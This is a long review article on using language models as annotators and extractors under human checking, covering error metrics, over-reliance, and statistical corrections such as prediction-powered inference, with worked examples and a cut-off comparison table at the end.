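# Language models as annotators with human validation: what the evidence shows

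## What it means for a language model to annotate, extract, advise or decide

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write in response to instructions. Organisations now use them to read documents and record their contents, work that clerks, research assistants and specialists used to do by hand. Many also ask them for conclusions. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in human decision-making and found 17 distinct roles, from a data processor that turns text into tables to a judge that grades other systems' output. More of the papers came from medicine than from any other field.

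A common view is that language models work better as annotators or extractors in a process with checks than as authorities whose decisions are final. Testing this view requires careful definitions, because "using a model" can mean several different jobs.

### One record, four roles

Suppose doctors have a radiology report on a patient with chest pain and want to know whether the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. A model annotates the report when it assigns a label from a fixed scheme, such as "mentions a possible clot" or "does not". It extracts when it copies stated facts into fields for the affected lung, the artery and the clot's size. It advises when it recommends a diagnosis to a doctor, who can accept or reject it. It decides when it issues the diagnosis and the hospital acts on it without needing anyone's agreement.

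By that last definition, even a tag can be a decision. If the hospital builds a patient registry from the model's tags and nobody reads them first, the model has decided who is in the registry.

When a language model moves from tagging medical reports to diagnosing patients, it has to answer a broader question, and its answer may be used without anyone confirming it. A sentence or two is enough to tell whether a report mentions a possible clot, whereas a diagnosis depends on the whole report, the patient's history and a judgment about doubtful signs. The broader question and the lack of confirmation do not have to go together. A hospital can let a model write complete diagnoses and require a doctor to sign each one, or let it tag thousands of reports that nobody will read again. If a study finds fewer errors in checked tags than in unchecked diagnoses, we therefore cannot tell whether the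 narrower question or the checking made the difference.

Research on automation drew this distinction long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions a machine should take over and to what extent. The functions usually fall into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study on the fairness of automating judges' work, uses a grid to combine such stages with levels of autonomy. Even the first stage can be fully autonomous in this grid, in which case the computer gathers, filters and ranks the material without showing the human any of it.

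Experiments often change both the question the machine answers and who makes the decision. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, but students with the highlighting version dealt with the misses faster. Since the two versions were equally reliable, the machine's role mattered. But the result cannot separate the effect of giving the machine a narrower question from the effect of leaving the decision to a person. Such findings may also not apply widely. Jamieson and Skraaning,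 human factors researchers replying to a commentary on this literature, agree that stage-and-level models may describe behaviour in complex workplaces poorly.

### Checks that remove errors and checks that count them

In a checked pipeline, people, rules or statistics test a model's outputs before anyone uses them. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe one for contracts. The model reports each fact with a verbatim quotation, a program looks for the quotation in the document, and a rule rejects the fact if the quotation is missing or if that type of document cannot state such a fact. This catches invented quotations but not plausible misreadings of genuine ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) describes the same gap in dictionary checks on the base forms of words. If a model gives "saw" as the base form of the verb in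 "she saw the scan", the check accepts it because "saw" is a dictionary entry, although the correct answer is "see". Checks can also make results worse. With a small open model, Handschuh and colleagues found that the strict quotation rule rejected correct values, and extraction scored 45 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone.

The term "human validation" often refers to two different ways of comparing a model's output with human judgment. In the first, a radiologist reads every tag the model assigns before it enters the record and corrects any errors they find. In the second, a radiologist labels perhaps 200 reports chosen at random, and the hospital compares these labels with the model's to estimate its error rate. This second method leaves the tags on all the other reports unchanged, though statisticians can use the comparison to correct a total calculated from the model's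 tags.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on language models' knowledge of syntax, used both. People checked every entry for two of its variables. For two others, they checked a random sample of 50 papers, counted incomplete entries as half correct, and found accuracy of 97 and 93 per cent. No entry scored zero, so three and seven of the 50 entries were incomplete. The team corrected these, but any similar faults in the unsampled papers remain.

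A human-coded sample can also be used to decide which models are good enough to annotate. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) had 17,930 conversation turns to code, too many to do by hand, so it first tested four models on items that humans had already coded. A model qualified for a field if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. The team set this rule before seeing any scores, so they could not choose a lenient one afterwards. However, because the threshold depends on how well the human coders agree, a mediocre model can qualify on a field where their agreement is poor.

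Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, base the choice of method on the task. When the dataset is large, the questions are simple and the tolerance for error is high, they would let the model do the coding and have people measure its errors on 100 to 200 random cases, separate from those used to choose the prompt. When the questions are complex and the dataset is small, they would have people make every final decision with the model's help.

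The harm from a remaining error depends on how the labels are used. If the hospital uses its tags to train a second program to spot clots, or to score that program, the tags become a supervision signal, meaning labels, scores or preferences that people use to train, evaluate or monitor an AI system. A mistaken tag can then affect more than one record, because the second program can learn the mistake.

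### What the error figures measure

Chappidi and colleagues ran an experiment that provides figures for the hospital example. They took 100 real radiology reports, 50 from patients with an embolism and 50 from patients without. They had excluded the easy reports, which used the word "embolism" or a variant of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read all 100 under several role instructions. In one version, the researchers told the model that a doctor had found no embolism and asked it for a second opinion. The table compares that result with the result of an invented labeller that makes the same number of errors in the opposite direction.

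| | GPT-4o, told that a doctor had found no clot | Invented labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Clots found | 40 | 50 |
| Clots missed | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 |
| Clear reports passed as clear | 50 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 100% | 83% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the reference label, which researchers treat as correct, although it usually comes from people, who make mistakes too. Precision is the share of alarms that are real clots. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real clots that the labeller finds. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and falls sharply if either one is low. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance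 agreement is how often two labellers would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. In the table, observed agreement is 0.9 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8.

One labeller misses ten people with clots, and the other flags ten people who have none, a difference that would matter to any patient. Yet the two have identical accuracy and kappa, and nearly identical F1. They differ in their error profile, which covers how many errors there are, of what kinds, on which items, and whether they lean in one direction.

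The mix of errors also changed with the wording of the role. When the prompt said that the doctor *had* found an embolism, GPT-4o missed five clots on the same reports and raised one false alarm, a shift that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.03). The model is old and the sample small, but the example shows why a model's accuracy figure means little without the instruction that produced it.

Samples with equal numbers of positive and negative cases overstate precision when positive cases are rarer in practice. Only 167 of the 3,082 reports in the pool the researchers sampled from were positive. A labeller that finds 90 per cent of clots and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clear reports, the rates GPT-4o had in the second version, would flag about 150 reports in that pool correctly and 58 wrongly. Its precision would be about 72 per cent, compared with 98 per cent in a balanced sample. A labeller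 that always answered "no clot" would be 95 per cent accurate in the same pool but have a kappa of zero.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to read the items that were rejected. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) used an automatic parser to find sentences with certain grammatical constructions. Two graduate students checked 1,500 of the sentences the parser had kept, which gave a precision of 92 to 96 per cent. In a sample of 200 rejected sentences, about 13 per cent had been wrongly rejected. Similarly, a hospital reviewer who sees only the reports a model has flagged will not see the clots it missed.

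### Over-reliance

Review of each item works only if the reviewer notices the errors. Failure to notice them is usually called over-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a doctor can distrust a program and still follow it to save time.

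Researchers disagree about which behaviour to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person first decided correctly, then saw incorrect advice and switched. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists other criteria, such as an acceptance rate above the system's own accuracy. The choice affects how many errors are attributed to the model. Suppose a model mislabels ten reports. Doctors working alone would make the same mistake on three of them, but doctors who see the model's labels make it on six. Counting every accepted error gives six, although the labels added only three.

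The stricter definition of over-reliance is therefore more useful. Under it, people over-rely on a model when they do worse on the items it gets wrong than they would have done without its help. Measuring this requires a baseline of unassisted answers. Researchers can ask each person for an answer before showing the model's suggestion, but people who have already committed to an answer may weigh the suggestion differently from people who see it at the outset. Using a separate group that works without suggestions avoids this problem.

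People can also reject correct advice, which the literature calls under-reliance. A reviewer who overrules every label never over-relies, but rejects all the correct labels too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test must score whether people catch errors together with whether they leave correct output alone.

### Evidence and authority

A reference label for whether a patient has a clot can be right or wrong, because the patient either has one or doesn't. Many labels in AI training concern less settled questions, such as which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to shape its behaviour. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds three accounts in the literature of what those judgments are for.

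On the extension account, annotators answer as the system's designers would, so the designers are free to overrule an annotator they think is wrong. OpenAI's InstructGPT project largely worked this way, and agreement with its researchers was one of the criteria for selecting labellers. On the evidence account, annotators tell the designers something they did not know, either about the facts or about what a community believes, so it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them without a reason. On the authority account, a judgment gives designers a reason to act because of who made it. Coyne doubts that a single annotator ever has this authority. A random or representative group might have it if the designers consent to be bound by the group's judgment.

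These accounts of annotation call for different tests. If annotators serve as an extension of the designers, they can be tested by how well they agree with the designers' own labels or with each other. Agreement with each other is also a suitable test if their labels are meant as evidence about facts. Neither test suits a panel meant to represent a divided public, because disagreement is part of what the panel should report.

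Coyne writes mostly about human annotators but, at least on one reading, counts a model that applies written principles to outputs as a source of evidence. Such a model can be tested by comparing its labels with good reference labels and counting the errors. If it matched the reference on all 100 radiology reports, it would be an excellent source of evidence about clots, but that record would not entitle it to decide whether a frail patient should accept the bleeding risk of a blood thinner.

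One objection is that a sufficiently accurate decision-maker might have authority because it achieves practical ends, which Coyne lists as a possible ground for authority. Perhaps it would for questions with a right answer. But the argument also requires the premise that people ought to defer to whatever gets the best results, and measuring accuracy cannot establish that premise.

### The claim in testable form

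Advocates of limited roles for models start from different places. Experts who took part in *GroundWork* (2026) welcomed help with retrieving, organising and summarising evidence, and kept professional judgment for themselves. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) has a model write candidate logical forms of sentences and a formal system verify them. A preference and a design are not yet evidence about errors. For that, the claim has to split into three propositions, each of which could turn out false:

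1. Models err less on narrow labelling than on whole decisions.
2. Human checking removes the errors that matter.
3. People and model together do better than people alone and better than the model alone.

Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 code newspaper articles about protests. It matched the human coding 84 per cent of the time on whether police were present, and about 50 per cent of the time on which of six size classes the protest belonged to. Its answers on police were also far more consistent over 25 repeated runs. This early result fits the view that models do better on narrow questions, but six classes leave more room for error than two, even for someone guessing, and both questions are labelling tasks. A fair test would ask the same model narrow and whole questions about the same documents and score the final outcome, because small errors accumulate. If a diagnosis rests on five extracted facts,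 each right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. Fixed labels can also hide doubt. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes model judges that recognise conflicting evidence but still pick a side because the label scheme requires it, and proposes that a separate component decide whether the system commits to the verdict.

The second proposition depends on which errors matter. A reviewer who corrects nine misspelt artery names but overlooks one missed clot has removed 90 per cent of the errors and left the most serious one. Researchers need to specify beforehand which errors are serious, then compare how often each type of error occurs before and after review.

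The third proposition is the most demanding because it needs two baselines, and many studies include only one. Handschuh and colleagues, who used rules rather than people as checks, report cases in which the model alone did as well as the combined system or better. The third proposition can fail even when the first two hold. If a model already makes fewer errors than its reviewers, they can catch every serious mistake and still lower overall accuracy by changing correct labels.

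## How a small human-checked sample corrects many model labels

Researchers often label documents to count or compare something, such as the share of reports that mention a blood clot at two hospitals. Individual labeling mistakes matter little for this purpose if they cancel out, but often they do not. Researchers can then use a few hundred human labels to correct the overall estimate without correcting the thousands of model labels individually.

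### Why accurate labels can give a wrong result

Suppose two hospitals each hold 5,000 radiology reports, and 10 per cent of the reports at each mention a clot. A model labels all 10,000 with 90 per cent accuracy, and its only mistakes are false alarms. Doctors at the first hospital fill in a template, so false alarms make up just 5 per cent of its reports. Doctors at the second dictate freely, and false alarms make up 15 per cent. The model's labels therefore give clot rates of 15 and 25 per cent, a gap of ten points where the true gap is zero. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8.4 to 11.6 points, and adding more reports labelled the same way would narrow it around ten points instead of zero.

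The mistakes cause this problem because they are correlated with the hospital, the variable under study. Errors unrelated to the hospital can also mislead. If the true rates were 10 and 20 per cent and the model got one label in ten wrong at random, the rates would appear to be 18 and 26 per cent. Most reports mention no clot, so most of the random errors are false alarms, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

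Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) state in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that uncorrected labels are safe only when their errors average zero at every value of the explanatory variables, which they rarely do. In their simulation, a regression using labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues found in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* that small error rates in image labels also caused substantial bias.

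The same problem can reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a model judge whose answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key for grading other models. Suppose the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, and the models it grades get all of those questions right plus some that it gets wrong. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time disagrees with the key on 5 per cent of questions, so it scores 95 per cent. A perfect model scores 90 per cent, and an exact copy of the judge scores 100 per cent.

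If a model judge keeps preferring longer answers, it may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's comparisons alone, however many there are, cannot separate these explanations, but that a few trusted labels can test for the bias. Among 15 judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so one judge's result is weak evidence about another's. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan likewise argue in *Large Language Models* (2025) that economists who measure a concept with a model need to combine its outputs with other data before drawing conclusions.

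### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference combines many model labels with a small human-labelled sample. The average human label equals the average model label plus the average difference between the two (human minus model). The model can cheaply label a large set of items to provide the average model label. People can estimate the average difference by labelling a random sample that the model has also labelled.

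corrected average = average model label in the large set + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

This estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. A model that flags too many items in the large set will, on average, flag too many in the sample by the same amount, and the second term takes the excess away. The cost is extra noise. With N model labels in the large set and n human labels in the sample, the variance of the estimate is

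variance of the model labels / N + variance of the differences / n

A large number of model-labeled items (N) makes the sampling error from those items tiny, but it doesn't reduce the error in the correction, which comes from the differences between human and model labels in the small checked sample. If people and the model disagree often, these differences can vary more than the human labels do. The corrected estimate is then less precise than one that uses only the human labels.

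Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model's contribution a weight:

tuned average = average human label in the sample + weight × (average model label in the large set − average model label in the sample)

A weight of one gives the plain correction, and a weight of zero uses the human labels alone. The part in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, so any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The estimate is most precise when the weight equals the covariance of the human and model labels divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the model labels. In large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

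How much the weight matters depends on the model and the amount of data. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the share of spiral galaxies from 1.36 million telescope images, the image classifier was so accurate that the plain and tuned versions gave nearly identical intervals, both much narrower than those from human labels alone. With 1,596 satellite observations of the Amazon, the plain version did worse than human labels alone once people had labelled a large part of the data, but the tuned version did better than both.

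### A worked example

A company wants to know what share of its chatbot's outputs are harmful. A model flags 1,300 of 10,000 outputs. In a separate random sample of 500, people and the model both label every output, with these results:

| | People flag it | People pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Model passes it | 8 | 432 | 440 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The model and people agree on 464 of the 500, or 92.8 per cent. In the sample, the model flags 12 per cent and people flag 8 per cent, so the model flags four percentage points too many. The plain correction subtracts those four points from the model's overall rate of 13 per cent, giving 9 per cent.

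The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth. Calculating it for the corrected estimate starts with the human label minus the model label for each output in the human sample. This difference is +1 for the 8 outputs that only people flagged, −1 for the 28 that only the model flagged, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 36/500 − 0.04², or 0.0704. The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.0704 / 500 plus 0.13 × 0.87 / 10,000 for the large set, or 0.000152, and the square root gives a standard error of 1.23 percentage points. The human sample alone gives 8.0 per cent with a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or 1.21 points, so adding 10,000 model labels with the plain correction makes the estimate slightly less precise.

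For the tuned version, the covariance is 32/500 − 0.08 × 0.12 = 0.0544, and the variance of the model's labels in the sample is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The weight is 0.0544 / (1.05 × 0.1056), or 0.49, and the estimate is 8 + 0.49 × (13 − 12), or about 8.5 per cent.

The weight reflects how much more often people flagged outputs that the model flagged (53 per cent) than outputs it passed (2 per cent). Each additional model flag therefore corresponds, on average, to about half an additional harmful output. The model flagged one percentage point more of the large set than of the sample, so the sample probably contained about half a percentage point too few harmful outputs by chance.

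Tuning multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by 1 − r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between human and model labels. Here r² is 0.38, which reduces the standard error to 0.97 points. A purely human sample would need about 780 labels to be that precise. (Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the variance of the model's labels from both sets together, which gives a weight of 0.46 and an equivalent human sample of about 760.) The model's labels agree with people's 93 per cent of the time but increase the effective size of the human sample by little more than half, because most of the agreement is on outputs that both passed, which provides little information about how many are harmful.

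An older method, which epidemiologists have used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, works from the model's error rates. In the sample, the model flags 80 per cent of harmful outputs (32 of 40) and 6.1 per cent of harmless ones (28 of 460). If no outputs were harmful, it would still flag 6.1 per cent, and if all were, it would flag 80. The observed 13 per cent lies between the two, and the harmful share follows from where it lies:

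harmful share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

That is (13 − 6.1) / (80 − 6.1), or 9.4 per cent. The standard error is about 1.6 points, the largest of any method here, because the true positive rate is estimated from only 40 outputs and dividing by 0.739 magnifies every error in the numerator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method is always less precise than plain prediction-powered inference. It also proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as any well-behaved method can be without further assumptions.

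| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 13.0% | 0.34 points | not comparable, because biased |
| Human sample alone | 8.0% | 1.21 points | 500 |
| Plain correction | 9.0% | 1.23 points | about 480 |
| Correction by error rates | 9.4% | 1.63 points | about 280 |
| Tuned correction | 8.5% | 0.97 points | about 780 |

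If the share of harmful outputs rises next month but the model's error rates stay the same, correction by error rates can still use the old sample to adjust the new count. The other two corrections would need a new sample.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harmful share and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This makes the answer less noisy, but it is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The method reduced mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, by up to about 9 per cent. A version that treated the judge's high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts separately reduced it by up to 30 per cent, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

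These methods give the company a good estimate of how many outputs are harmful, but they don't show which individual labels are wrong. If the sample is typical, about 610 of the model's 1,300 flagged outputs are harmless, and about 160 of the 8,700 it passed are harmful. If the company blocks every flagged output, it will still block the roughly 610 harmless ones.

### Correcting a regression

Many studies ask how a label varies with something else, such as the hospital or the year. For these, Egami and colleagues propose design-based supervised learning. The researcher chooses documents for experts to label, with a known probability for each document. A statistical model then learns from the experts' labels to predict what an expert would say about any document, using the language model's label and the explanatory variables. Finally, the researcher replaces each label with a "pseudo-outcome"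 and runs the regression on those. For a document that no expert has read, the pseudo-outcome is just the prediction. For one that an expert has read, it is

prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection

Suppose a report mentions a clot, so its correct label is 1, the prediction is 0.5, and experts read one report in 20. The report's pseudo-outcome is 0.5 if experts don't read it and 0.5 + 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10.5 if they do. Neither number makes sense as a label, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1, the correct label. The errors cancel in any average or regression over many reports. In the two-hospital example, expert labels would lower the second hospital's inflated rate more than the first's, and the false gap would tend to disappear.

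The guarantee holds even when the model's predictions are poor, though better predictions make the estimate more precise. On 18 datasets, the method kept bias low, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Its total error was similar to that of methods without this guarantee. Researchers have since tested such corrections on 2,361 hypotheses.

### The limit on savings

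Dorner and colleagues prove that better statistics or many more model labels cannot, in general, make human labels nearly unnecessary. With unlimited model labels, the tuned correction multiplies the effective size of the human sample by at most 1/(1 − r²). No other unbiased method can beat this limit if it uses only the yes-or-no scores and people label a simple random sample. In the worked example, the limit is 1.61. Labelling ten million outputs with the model instead of 10,000 would raise the effective size of the sample of 500 human labels from about 780 to about 810.

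Their main theorem concerns judges that grade a model at least as good as themselves. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are, then r² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a chatbot fails on 8 of every 100 outputs and a judge gets 8 of every 100 verdicts wrong. The judge is most useful if it catches all 8 failures and its 8 mistakes are all false alarms. Even then, half of its flags are wrong. In this case r² is 0.46, so each human label is worth 1.84 labels used without the judge. If the failure rate and the judge's error rate fall together, this best-case figure approaches 2 but never reaches it. If some of the judge's mistakes are missed failures instead, the gain is smaller.

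The company's figures narrowly miss the theorem's condition, because the judge is right slightly more often (92.8 per cent) than the graded model's outputs are harmless (92 per cent). For such cases, Dorner and colleagues derive a looser cap of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the graded model's. Here ε is 36/40, or 0.9, so the cap is about 2.2. The actual gain is about 1.6, well below the cap.

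The gains were also modest on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, grades from strong 2024 models less than doubled the value of human labels, except when the model being graded was Llama 2 7B, which is much weaker. The gain stayed below a factor of two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a weaker model than itself. Gains were larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of single answers. With a large Llama 3.1 judge, the gain then slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, but it stayed below two for models as good as the judge.

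High agreement with people does not guarantee that a model's labels will save any human labels. A labeller that flagged 8 per cent of the company's outputs at random would agree with people 85 per cent of the time and get the average right, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

But the theorem's ceiling of two does not apply to every use of model labels. Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, so a judge can make far fewer mistakes than the model it grades. Many annotation projects also don't involve grading a model. If the company's model had flagged 40 of the 500 sampled outputs, people had agreed with 38 of those flags, and overall agreement had been 99.2 per cent, the ceiling would have been more than nine. With 10,000 model labels, each human label would have been worth almost seven. Raising agreement from 93 to 99 per cent would have increased the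 share of human labels saved from about a third to 85 per cent.

### What breaks the guarantees

All these guarantees hold only if the researcher knows each item's chance of being selected for the sample and no item's chance is zero. The chances can differ between items. Suppose the company's reviewers read only flagged outputs, as many real reviewers do, so that unflagged outputs have no chance of selection. They would estimate that 6.9 per cent of all outputs are harmful, and miss about another 1.6 per cent that are harmful but that the model passed.

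The human labels must also be accurate, because a correction moves the estimate towards the average of the labels people would have given. If the true rate is 8 per cent and reviewers miss a quarter of harmful outputs, the corrected estimate will be near 6 per cent. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around that figure but doesn't remove the error.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of checking to correct errors in the human labels. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert gives a final ruling on a random part of it, in which items the coders disagree on are more likely to be included. The expert's rulings correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, this gave 10 to 17 per cent less error than using only the expert-reviewed items, provided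 the coders' labels carried useful information. The expert must also review some items on which the coders agree, to catch mistakes they share. The method assumes the expert is correct. For subjective questions, Chew and Williams define the right label as the one their review procedure would produce, so the correction cannot test whether the procedure itself is sound.

The human-checked sample and the large model-labeled set have to come from the same population. Otherwise, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) warn in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, the correction can be biased. For example, if a chatbot gains many new users who ask different questions, last year's sample may misstate how often the model mislabels this year's chatbot outputs.

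The labelling model can also change. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that companies may alter their models without telling users. This takes less work to fix than a change in the data, because the human labels on the old sample are still good. The team can run the new model on the same 500 outputs and recalculate. But it should not use those 500 to choose its prompt, because it would tend to pick one that happens to work better on them than on the rest.

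### Where to spend human labels

In the worked example, a random draw put 60 of the 500 human labels on flagged outputs. People rejected nearly half of the model's flags but overruled only 2 per cent of its passes, so checking more of the flagged outputs would have made the estimate more precise. With the same 500 labels, the company could have drawn about 180 flagged and 320 passed outputs at random, then weighted each group by its share of the large set. The standard error would have been about 0.83 points, which a simple random sample would need more than 1,000 human labels to match. To choose the split, the company would have needed rough error rates in advance, perhaps from a small pilot.

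Dorner and colleagues name this kind of sampling as a possible way around their limit, which assumes simple random sampling. In their tests, they compared it with a human-only sample divided up in the same way. The model's labels still rarely more than doubled the value of the human labels when the model graded the strongest models.

Organisations with many questions to answer must also divide their labels between them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, study surveys in which a model predicts how each person would answer. They define a question's "rectification difficulty" as the variance that remains after the tuned correction has made the best use of the model. The number of human answers to collect for a question should then be proportional to

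√(importance × difficulty / cost per answer)

Because the number of human answers grows with the square root of a question's difficulty, a question that is four times as difficult gets only twice as many. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In one survey, GPT-4o agreed fairly well with people on average, yet the best weight for its answers was zero on 26 of the 68 questions.

A team cannot measure a question's difficulty before anyone has answered it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program on past surveys to predict difficulty from a question's wording. In two surveys, using these predictions to allocate human answers, together with the tuned correction, reduced mean squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 per cent compared with dividing human answers equally and ignoring the language model. With answers divided equally, the tuned correction reduced error by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent,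 so most of the improvement came from deciding how many people to ask each question.

Ye, Lyu and Tao instead estimate each question's difficulty during the survey. After each human answer, their method updates its estimates and assigns the next answer to the question with the greatest expected gain for the cost. In simulations, it needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer human labels than dividing them equally among the questions and applying the same tuned correction. In a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5 per cent, even though the hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest.

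### Asking the model for probabilities

The label "harmful" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 55 or 99 per cent. Wang and Li (2026) tested whether keeping the probabilities helps in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in three datasets: opinion in news sentences, hate speech in online comments and types of protest event. They then ran the same regressions with the probabilities and with only the most likely category. Unlike sending doubtful items to people, this approach does not change any item's label.

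Probabilities reduced error in all nine combinations of model and dataset with human correction, but in only five without it. The reduction was 3.4 to 20.8 per cent with the plain correction and 0.6 to 4.1 per cent with design-based supervised learning, which had already learned from the human labels how the model's answers relate to them.

On the hate speech and protest data, the plain correction with single labels did worse than the human sample alone for all three 2026 models, as in the worked example. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities did better than the human sample alone in all nine cases. Error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so this improvement was equivalent to having 18 to 61 per cent more human labels.

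On the protest data, however, regressions using any of the three models' uncorrected labels came closer to the human-coded result than any corrected version did. The uncorrected labels had little bias there, and correcting it with 450 human labels added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. On the news sentences, design-based correction improved the results from Qwen's labels. A team cannot tell from the model's labels alone whether correction would help, so it needs some human labels to find out.

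## Studies that score model labels against human labels

Early studies of language models as annotators counted how many of a model's labels matched human labels. Later studies also checked whether an analysis leads to the same conclusion with either set of labels.

### Results that vary from task to task

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported that ChatGPT outperformed workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, on a variety of text annotation tasks. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) argued that a model's success on a few tasks does not guarantee success on others. They also worried that models might have memorised the answers to public test datasets during training, so they had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from recent journal articles, using 11 datasets from password-protected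 archives or the original researchers. GPT-4 labelled about 200,000 texts for $420.

GPT-4's median accuracy was 85 per cent and its median F1 was 0.71, but on nine of the 27 tasks either precision or recall was below 0.5. On one task, only 3 per cent of the texts it flagged belonged to the category. F1 ranged from 0.26 to 0.81 within a single dataset, so a good score on one question did not guarantee a good score on another question about the same documents. Recall was higher than precision on 20 tasks, so on those tasks GPT-4 flagged more texts than people had. Flagging too many texts does less harm if people review the flags.

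Revising the instructions after seeing GPT-4's mistakes usually improved performance only a little, so poor instructions did not seem to be the main cause. Pangakis and colleagues recommend that at least two experts label 250 to 1,250 random texts for every new task, and that researchers reserve some of these for a final test. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2025), the later conference version, added a comparison with classifiers trained on human labels and again found that quality was generally high but varied widely between tasks.

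### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

In 2025, another team tested how model labels affect a study's findings. They gave 37 annotation tasks from published social science research to 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

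A model's labels could show a difference that the human labels did not, miss one that they did, or reverse its direction. The table gives the rates for three of the models and for random labels.

| Source of labels | Differences invented | Differences missed | Differences reversed | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
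| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

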